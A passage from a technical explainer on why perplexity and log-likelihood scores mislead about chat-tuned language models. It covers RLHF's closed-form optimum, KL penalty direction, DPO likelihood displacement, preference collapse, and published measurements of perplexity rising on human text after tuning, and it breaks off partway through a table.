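# Why held-out perplexity and log-likelihood scoring mislead about chat-tuned language models

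## What likelihood scores measure and what chat tuning changes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and at each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Researchers have long scored language models by the probabilities they assign to existing text. The best-known score of this kind, perplexity, comes from speech recognition.

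Developers build chat-tuned models in two phases. They first train a base model to predict the next token of a large body of text, then train it further to answer users. An evaluator can compute perplexity or log-likelihood for both models with the same code. But these scores still measure how well a model predicts text, even though the second phase trains it for a different task.

### Log-likelihood, perplexity and bits per byte

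The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For a text *y* of *N* tokens that follows a prompt *x*:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The prompt may be empty. Log-likelihoods are zero or negative, and a value nearer zero means a more probable text. The score also takes little compute. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that one pass through the model yields its predictions for every position at once, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

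Dividing by the number of tokens and reversing the sign gives the cross-entropy, or average log loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log P(y \mid x)\right)$$

Take the sentence "Cats chase mice." and suppose that a tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits it into four. A model might give them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
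|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/32 | 5 |
| chase | 1/8 | 3 |
| mice | 1/8 | 3 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

A token's loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. The losses add up to 12 bits, so the model gives the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. The average over the four tokens is 3 bits, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. With natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is −8.32 and the average loss is 2.08, which gives the same perplexity because *e* to the power 2.08 is about 8. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023), a protocol for comparing language models at different scales of compute, interprets perplexity as the effective vocabulary size of a uniform model, so on this sentence the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among eight tokens.

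Perplexity depends on how many tokens the tokeniser splits a text into. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096, which is 12 bits in total. The first model splits the sentence into four tokens, averaging 3 bits each, so its perplexity is 8. The second splits it into six tokens, averaging 2 bits each, so its perplexity is 4, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well.

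Bits per byte repairs this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, *B*, which no tokeniser can alter:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 P(y \mid x)}{B} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

"Cats chase mice." is 16 bytes long, including spaces and the full stop, so both models score 12/16 = 0.75 bits per byte. The conversion works because a text's total information doesn't depend on the unit used to count it, as Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019) point out for words and bytes in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, uses bits per byte where vocabularies have to differ. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical token at around four bytes, which is enough for a rough conversion by eye.

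Bits per byte gives the same score to models that make the same predictions, but the tokeniser affects that score even before training starts, so the common description "tokeniser-agnostic" is too strong. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored models that had learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. On English web text, the best score came from a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens two released tokenisers differed by 0.88 bits per byte. A tokeniser can give an untrained model a head start because its vocabulary is built from data. Common strings become single tokens, so an even spread over tokens already favours common text.

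A base model and the chat model tuned from it normally share a tokeniser, so this problem mostly concerns comparisons between model families. Perplexity also depends on how much context the model has for each token. Many documents are too long for a model to process at once, so evaluators often cut them into chunks that do not overlap. The first tokens of each chunk then lose the earlier text that would have made them easier to predict. Two published perplexities for the same model and corpus can therefore differ only because the documents were split differently.

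### Why log loss suits a base model

Pretraining, the phase that produces a base model, maximises the average log-likelihood of the training text. Held-out perplexity is computed from the same average on text that the developers kept out of training, so it tests a base model on the objective it was trained for.

A model gets the lowest average log loss only by stating the true probabilities. Suppose that in human writing a certain phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that states exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 averages 1.10 bits, because its loss is so high when "coffee" appears, and one that gives each word 0.5 averages 1.00. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, and Schaeffer and Koyejo note that the log loss behind bits per byte has this property. The 0.7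 and 0.9 models have different log losses even though both would guess "tea" and be right equally often.

The 0.9 model's 0.22-bit excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution *q* to the model's distribution *p*.

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \text{expected log loss} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

*H(q)* is the entropy of the text itself, the part of the loss that no model can remove. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. The tea example gives 0.17 bits with the model's distribution first and 0.22 with the data's first. Because *H(q)* does not depend on the model, maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence with the data's distribution first. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive this result in their survey, *Reinforcement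 Learning for LLM Post-Training*. They add that pretraining weights every token equally, whatever its quality or later use. A good base model imitates its corpus faithfully, including text nobody would want from an assistant.

### The stages of chat tuning

By default, a base model continues text rather than answering the user. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two large models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and facts about the calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a chat-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers' recipes for chat tuning vary, but they rely mainly on four methods.

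Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss function as pretraining but applies it to a narrower kind of text, prompts paired with answers worth imitating. The objective is still likelihood, so SFT trains the model to give each token of the example answer a high probability. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that developers usually mask the prompt so that the loss covers only the answer.

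Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

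where π is the model in training, *r* is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the output of SFT. The constant β sets the price of departing from it. The KL term here has the tuned model first, so both terms average over answers that the model itself writes, whereas pretraining averages over text from the corpus. No human-written answer appears in the formula. Its only link to human writing runs through the reward and the reference policy, and the distribution that maximises it has a closed form, which the next section takes up.

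Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without sampling. It works from a fixed set of prompts, each with a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, and Lambert writes its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

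with σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. DPO rewards that margin. The formula has no separate term for how probable the chosen answer is.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead of human preferences to score answers. The reward is typically 1 if the checker finds the answer correct and 0 if it does not. In one of Lambert's examples, the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the checker extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For code, the checker runs unit tests. During training, the model generates several answers to each question and is updated towards the correct ones. Training repeats the same questions, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes, compared with one or two in SFT. With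 this kind of reward, every correct solution gets the same score, however ordinary or strange its wording.

### The chat template

All of these stages present conversations to the model in a fixed layout called the chat template. The template wraps each message in markers, which are special tokens that show its role and where it starts and ends. The usual roles are system (standing instructions), user and assistant. Software flattens the conversation into one sequence and normally ends it with a marker that opens an assistant turn. The model then continues the sequence until it produces the closing marker. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that a chat model is still only continuing a sequence of tokens. Without the opening marker, it may continue the user's message instead of replying. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from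 the same base model but use different markers, and the documentation warns that using the wrong ones can make performance drastically worse.

An evaluator scoring text with a chat-tuned model has to choose where to put it in the chat template, a choice that barely arises with a base model. A newspaper paragraph can go in without any template markers, inside a user turn, which SFT usually masks, or inside an assistant turn, as if the model had written it in reply to a request. Each placement conditions the paragraph on different tokens, so its log-likelihood is undefined until the evaluator specifies the placement.

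### Whose text the model scores

It also matters who wrote the text. When a model scores someone else's writing, it receives the real preceding tokens at every position and only assigns a probability to the next one, so its own predictions never become part of the context. Text the model generates itself is called on-policy text. RLHF and RLVR train on it, while SFT and standard DPO train on fixed collections of answers.

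The average loss on human text equals *H(q)* + KL(*q* ‖ *p*), which gets close to its minimum, *H(q)*, only if the model's distribution matches human writing. On the model's own samples, the average loss equals *H(p)*, the entropy of the model's distribution, which is low whenever the model concentrates its probability on a few continuations. Low perplexity on those samples therefore indicates a narrow distribution, but does not alone show that the distribution is good. The model that puts 0.9 on "tea" has an average loss of 1.10 bits per choice on human text and only 0.47 on its own, while the model with the true probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 on both.

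### Four inferences from a likelihood

Evaluators use these scores for chat-tuned models as they do for base models, and draw four different inferences from them. Each inference has some justification when the model was trained to maximise likelihood, but needs its own evidence once tuning has optimised something else.

Evaluators infer from a low perplexity on held-out text that a model predicts text well and so has learned a good deal about language and what people write about. They compare likelihoods to infer which answer a model would give. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues describe can compute the log-likelihood of every option and record the highest-scoring one as the model's choice, without the model generating any text. Evaluators also treat the size of a probability as a measure of confidence, assuming that answers with a probability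 of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. When a text scores unusually well, they infer that the text, perhaps a benchmark question, was in the model's training data.

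## Why preference tuning lowers the probability of human-written text

The RLHF training objective has an exact solution. Under fairly broad conditions, that solution gives human-written text a lower probability than the reference policy did, even if the model has forgotten nothing. This explains a rise in perplexity after RLHF more simply than forgetting does.

### The distribution that maximises reward minus a KL penalty

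Both terms of the RLHF objective average over the model's own answers, so for a fixed prompt *x* they fit under one expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator gives every answer a positive weight, but the weights do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, the normaliser *Z*, turns them into a probability distribution:

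$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log *Z*. The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for RLVR; only the source of the reward differs. In both cases, if one answer's reward is β higher than another's, the update multiplies its probability relative to the other's by *e*, about 2.7. A difference of 3β multiplies it by about 20.

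### How the loss on a body of text changes

Taking logarithms of the optimum gives the new loss on any single answer: the old loss, plus log *Z*, minus the answer's reward divided by β. Averaged over a body of text with distribution *q*, the change is

$$\Delta L = \log Z - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(x,y)]}{\beta}$$

With several prompts, both terms are also averages over the prompts. An answer becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds β log *Z*, which lies between the average and the highest reward of the reference policy's answers.

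Now suppose the text follows the reference policy, so that *q* = π_ref. *Z* is then the average of *e*^(r/β) over the text. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log *Z* is at least the average reward divided by β. The loss therefore cannot fall. It stays the same only if every answer has the same reward, and otherwise it rises by exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π\*). When the rewards differ little, the rise is close to their variance divided by 2β². The loss rises because raters like some human-written answers more than others, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change the loss.

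The formula is in nats (units of natural logarithm) per answer, while perplexity is calculated per token. A rise of 5 nats on a 100-token answer is 0.05 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 5%.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible single-token continuations, and people write each half the time. The reference policy has learned this exactly, so it assigns each a probability of 0.5. Raters prefer one continuation, which has a reward of 2β, while the other has a reward of 0. The weights are 0.5 × *e*² = 3.69 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so *Z* is 4.19 and the tuned probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119.

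On human text, log *Z* is 1.43 and the average reward divided by β is 1. The loss rises by the difference, 0.43 nats, from 0.69 to 1.13, and perplexity rises from 2 to about 3.09. But the tuned model still contains all of the reference policy's information about human writing, because anyone who knows the rewards can divide each probability by *e*^(r/β), rescale, and recover the original 0.5 and 0.5.

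Larger reward gaps, or a smaller β with the same rewards, widen the split:

| Reward gap | Tuned probabilities | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2β | 0.881 / 0.119 | 3.09 | 1.44 |
| 4β | 0.982 / 0.018 | 7.52 | 1.09 |
| 6β | 0.998 / 0.002 | 20.1 | 1.02 |

The same change makes human text harder for the model to predict and its own text easier.

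### Why the KL penalty does not prevent this

The KL penalty is meant to keep the tuned model near the reference policy, but it doesn't prevent a rise in loss on human text. The penalty, KL(tuned ‖ reference), is an average over the tuned model's own outputs, so an answer the model has nearly stopped writing hardly affects it. The loss on human text depends on KL(data ‖ tuned), where that answer is weighted by how often people write it.

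Take a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999, 0.001). In the penalised direction it costs

$$0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.5} + 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.5} \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

and in the direction that sets the loss on human text it costs

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 2.76 \text{ nats}$$

Perplexity on human text rises from 2 to about 32. If the model cut the probability of the second continuation to one in a million, the penalty would still be below 0.70 nats, because it cannot exceed ln 2 here. The added loss on human text would reach 6.2 nats, and it has no upper limit. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof: when the reference policy is the first argument, the divergence grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

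The move also raises the objective. When the rewards differ by 6.9β, (0.999, 0.001) is the optimum, and moving there adds 3.45β to the average reward for a penalty of 0.69β. The asymmetry disappears for small moves. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45), the KL divergence is 0.005 nats in either direction.

Developers have a practical reason to put the tuned model first. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that this direction needs only samples from the model in training, while the other needs samples from the target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with the tuned model first in a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, and suggests that the other direction keeps more randomness than mathematical reasoning can use.

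Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would not reliably solve the problem either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, both directions tend to define target distributions that concentrate their probability. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward term creates this pressure and the KL term only opposes it.

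Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. They compare it with training that has no penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, and against that baseline they are right. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does, so the log-likelihood of a human sentence stays finite, though it can still be very low.

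### Where real training departs from the formula

The proof that tuning cannot lower the loss assumes that the text is sampled from the reference policy. Human text may follow a different distribution, and if it contains enough of what raters like, tuning makes it more probable. In the worked example, tuning lowers the loss if people choose the favoured continuation more than about 72% of the time while the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.5.

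Under RLVR, the change in a human-written solution's probability depends on whether the solution is correct. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, nearly all the probability lies on correct answers. Each correct solution becomes about four times as probable, so its log-probability rises by 1.4 nats, while that of each wrong solution falls by 8.6 nats. Log-likelihood would therefore improve on a corpus of correct human solutions but might fall sharply on ordinary student work.

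Real training also stops short of π\*. Common algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges, and developers end runs early. If a half-finished run resembled the optimum for a larger β, the loss would already have risen, but by less than at π\*. Training is not guaranteed to follow that path, though. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that early stopping reduces the bias of KL-penalised training but cannot remove it, because the target itself is biased.

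A trained model may sometimes concentrate its probability more than π\* does. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, π\* keeps the same relative probabilities among correct answers as the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that if a network cannot represent this target, a small β favours whichever distribution it can represent that has the highest rate of correct answers, even if that distribution has lost most of the variety.

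The objective differs most from a perplexity test in its prompts. It averages over the prompts in the tuning set and the answers to them. A newspaper paragraph without template markers is not an answer to any of those prompts, so the objective has no term for it. Tuning changes the paragraph's probability only because the same weights produce all of the model's predictions. The size and even the direction of this generalisation from tuned prompts to other text have to be measured, and the next section reports the measurements.

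### Likelihood displacement

DPO aims at the same optimum without computing *Z*. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices, models the probability that a rater prefers one answer as the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. As Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, the term β log *Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the remaining expression is the DPO loss. DPO therefore takes little compute to run. But *Z* also fixed the level of the two probabilities, and without it the loss on a pair depends only on their ratio.

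Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.40 each, leaving 0.20 for all other answers. A model that gives them 0.40 and 0.04, respectively, has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.20 and 0.02. In the second model, the preferred answer has lost half its probability, and answers outside the pair now share 0.78.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls. Such a drop can be consistent even with the optimum, where a preferred answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log *Z*. Beating one rival doesn't guarantee this, because better answers may exist that no rater saw.

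To rule out complicated causes, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with ten runs per setting. The table gives the average of the largest fall during training for some of the pairs:

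| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space; spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |

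Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. In the first row, the probability of "Yes" falls almost to zero, but much of the change is in capitalisation and spacing, and the model has not switched to the opposite answer. Scoring only the original token would show a collapse. Displacement is catastrophic when probability moves to a much worse answer, as when training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" makes it say "Yes". The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function.

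A model computes token probabilities by comparing its hidden state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token scores highly when its vector lines up with the hidden state. Preference training with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors. Subtracting two similar vectors cancels much of what they share, in this case the sense of refusal, and the remainder may line up with an unrelated or opposite token.

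For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

Here *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the sums of the hidden states the model produces along the preferred and the rejected answer. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, which is a strong simplification, so the empirical check matters. In that check, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each group taken from a different point in the ranking by CHES score. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the low-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the preferred and rejected answers did not predict the fall.

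Razin and colleagues' comparison suggests that the similarity between two answers has to be measured inside the model, because similar wording is a poor guide to it. This complicates the common account that displacement comes from pairs whose answers resemble each other. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, trace displacement to such pairs, and they found one in UltraFeedback in which both answers read "Female." *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise proves that the preferred answer's probability can fall when the two answers are similar. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a pair also raised the probability of a paraphrase of the preferred answer, so lowering the probability of a near-copy could plausibly lower the preferred answer's probability too.

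Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained two small chat-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised them, but by less.

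Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has improved models there. It is also avoidable, because the preferred answers became more probable when they trained on a set of more varied answers that people had labelled. Even so, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists displacement as a critical problem for DPO and related methods.

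Displacement also occurs on pairs outside the training set. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B before and after DPO on test pairs and found that the average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell. Their remedy multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a factor below 1. This raises the preferred answer's probability but shrinks the margin between the two answers, which DPO trains the model to widen.

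Pipano and colleagues attribute the weakness to the DPO loss. They show that the same loss follows from two optimization problems, one whose penalty covers all possible answers and one whose penalty covers only the answers in the training data. For each answer the penalty involves *t* log *t*, where *t* is the tuned probability divided by the reference probability. Summed over all possible answers, this is the KL divergence, which is lowest when every *t* is 1, but the sum over only two answers is lowest when each *t* is 1/*e*. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the solution to the second problem lowers every training answer to at most 1/*e*, or 37%, of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues replace *t* log *t* with a function whose minimum is at 1, and report less displacement with competitive performance.

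These experiments show that preference tuning can lower the probability of text that raters chose. Most of them score answers written by language models, so they do not directly measure the effect on human writing.

### When a higher likelihood makes answers worse

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping preferred answers probable gives a better model, as it should if displacement were simply a defect. They trained a 7B and a 35B model with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each method, and tracked the log-likelihood of preferred answers on held-out pairs. They measured quality by using a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of other chat models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

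Shi and colleagues found that the best models had middling likelihoods, and they call excess likelihood "over-optimisation". For both model sizes, a curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line. Combining a high likelihood for preferred answers with a low one for rejected answers did not give the best results. Several developers add a loss term to keep up the likelihood of preferred answers, but over-optimisation could still occur with it.

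Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood scored better on two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA. Models that gave them a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, which helped up to a point. Shi and colleagues found two signs that likelihood had fallen too far. With DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most probable next tokens rose and then began to fall, often at about the same time as the win probability did. With the hinge loss, that entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so the model chose unlikely tokens more often and its output became more random.

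A proprietary reward model scored the answers, and its scores may differ from people's judgments. The relation is also a correlation across training settings, so differences in likelihood may not have caused the differences in answer quality. Still, the evidence undermines the habit of picking the checkpoint that gives good answers the highest probability.

### Preference collapse and its remedy

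The closed-form optimum has a further consequence for text that expresses minority tastes. Xiao and colleagues restrict it to two answers. The tuned model's preference between them is the reference policy's preference multiplied by the reward model's, then rescaled to add up to 1:

$$p(y_1) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1) + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\,p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_2)}$$

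Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of coffee to one of tea, the reward model captures this perfectly, and β is 1. If the reference policy suggests tea 90% of the time, the tuned model still suggests it 86% of the time. If the reference policy suggests each drink half the time, the tuned model matches people's 60–40 split, but only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same rewards make it suggest coffee 98% of the time.

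As the reference policy's preference approaches 0 or 1, so does the tuned model's, regardless of what people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy's preference was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. If so, some of the apparent collapse reflects differences in length more than differences in opinion.

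Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the negative log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. By the same algebra as before, the optimal policy is then proportional to *e*^r and doesn't depend on the reference policy, so the model's preferences match the reward model's exactly.

In practice, the remedy often produced text that was not language. On OPT-1.3B, it raised perplexity to about 2,344, against about 7 for standard RLHF. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the remedy and 5.48 with standard RLHF. According to the formula Xiao and colleagues give, these perplexities are measured on the model's own answers, not on human text. The likely cause is that meaningless strings far outnumber sensible answers, and the reference policy was no longer keeping them improbable. A sensible answer might have a reward 10 points above gibberish, which makes it about 22,000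 times as probable as any one meaningless string. But if there are a million such strings for every sensible answer, the model will write a sensible answer only about 2% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference policy, and penalise departures from that policy elsewhere. This version cut the mismatch between the model's and the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, relative to standard RLHF, but it still raised perplexity. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, perplexity was 4.82 under standard RLHF, 5.64 at the cut-off with the best match and 10.73 at a looser one. Entropy fell over the same settings, from 1.05 to 0.79 and 0.56, even though the bonus rewards variety. A few very improbable answers could explain why perplexity rose while entropy fell, because this perplexity averages exponentials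 and one extreme answer can dominate it.

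## How perplexity changes after tuning: the measurements

In published comparisons, chat tuning nearly always raises perplexity on human-written text and lowers it on text the model wrote itself. The rise on human text ranges from about 14% to about 100%, depending on the model and the text. Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024.

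### Perplexity on human-written text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic comparison, scored two base models (Llama 2 and OLMo) and chat models tuned from them (Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 and a version of OLMo trained with RLHF). Its nine corpora fall into four groups: typical pretraining text (Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the web crawl C4), text that appeared after the models were built (BBC stories and arXiv papers), a set of instructions with answers, and three collections of chats with assistants.

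The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models in all four groups. Memorised training text can't explain the base models' advantage on the recent articles. The rise on chats and instructions is more surprising, since chat tuning uses that kind of material, but it is consistent with the reward formula.

Perplexity could also rise because a model's probabilities have become too extreme, even if the likely tokens are still in the right order. Li and colleagues tested this with the Shannon Game, which ignores the probabilities and counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. They used LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a narrative passage. Llama 2 7B averaged 7.62 wrong guesses before tuning and 9.99 after, and its rate of exact answers fell from 68.4% to 56.7%. At 70B, the exact-answer rate fell only slightly, from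 67.6% to 66.5%, but wrong guesses still rose from 6.18 to 8.64. The larger model's first guess was about as good as before, but when that guess was wrong, the right word was further down the list on average.

Li and colleagues plot their perplexities without listing them. Exact figures for some of the same models appear in a study of human reading by Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*. They scored two collections of English text, the Dundee Corpus and the Natural Stories Corpus:

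| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.4 | 153.5 | 45.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 | 123.4 | 41.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.3 | 112.1 | 37.6 | 52.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 97.9 | 131.5 | 49.6 | 63.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 77.7 | 92.5 | 41.5 | 47.3 |

The perplexity values are high because they are per word rather than per token, and because the models saw only the earlier words of the same sentence. On the Dundee Corpus, tuning doubled the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, which adds one bit per word to its cross-entropy. Perplexity rose less for the larger Llama 2 models. On Natural Stories, it rose by 35% to 41% at all three sizes, so it is unclear whether tuning affects larger models less.

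Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, used a much larger sample, about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Per-word perplexity rose from 9.86 for Llama 2 7B to 13.91 for its chat version, and from 9.80 for OLMo 2 7B to 12.76 for its DPO version, equivalent to 0.50 and 0.38 more bits per word. Moving from the 7B to the 13B base model improved the score by about 0.17 bits per word in both families, so tuning changed the score two to three times as much as nearly doubling the model's size did. The sample comes from Dolma, a pretraining corpus, and the base models may have been trained on some of it, which would exaggerate the gap.

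### Which text became harder or easier to predict

Tjuatja and Neubig's main aim was to find the kinds of text behind such differences. For each word, their method joins a numerical representation of the word in its context, taken from a separate network, to the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such representations into a few recurring features, then groups words that occur in similar contexts and that the same model predicts better. Tjuatja and Neubig kept only groups with a clear difference in probability. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the groups, and they checked the labels by hand. Some of the groups are:

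| Kind of text | Better model | Median difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Library credits in document metadata | Llama 2 base | 0.95 |
| Double commas in parish registers | Llama 2 base | 0.64 to 0.73 |
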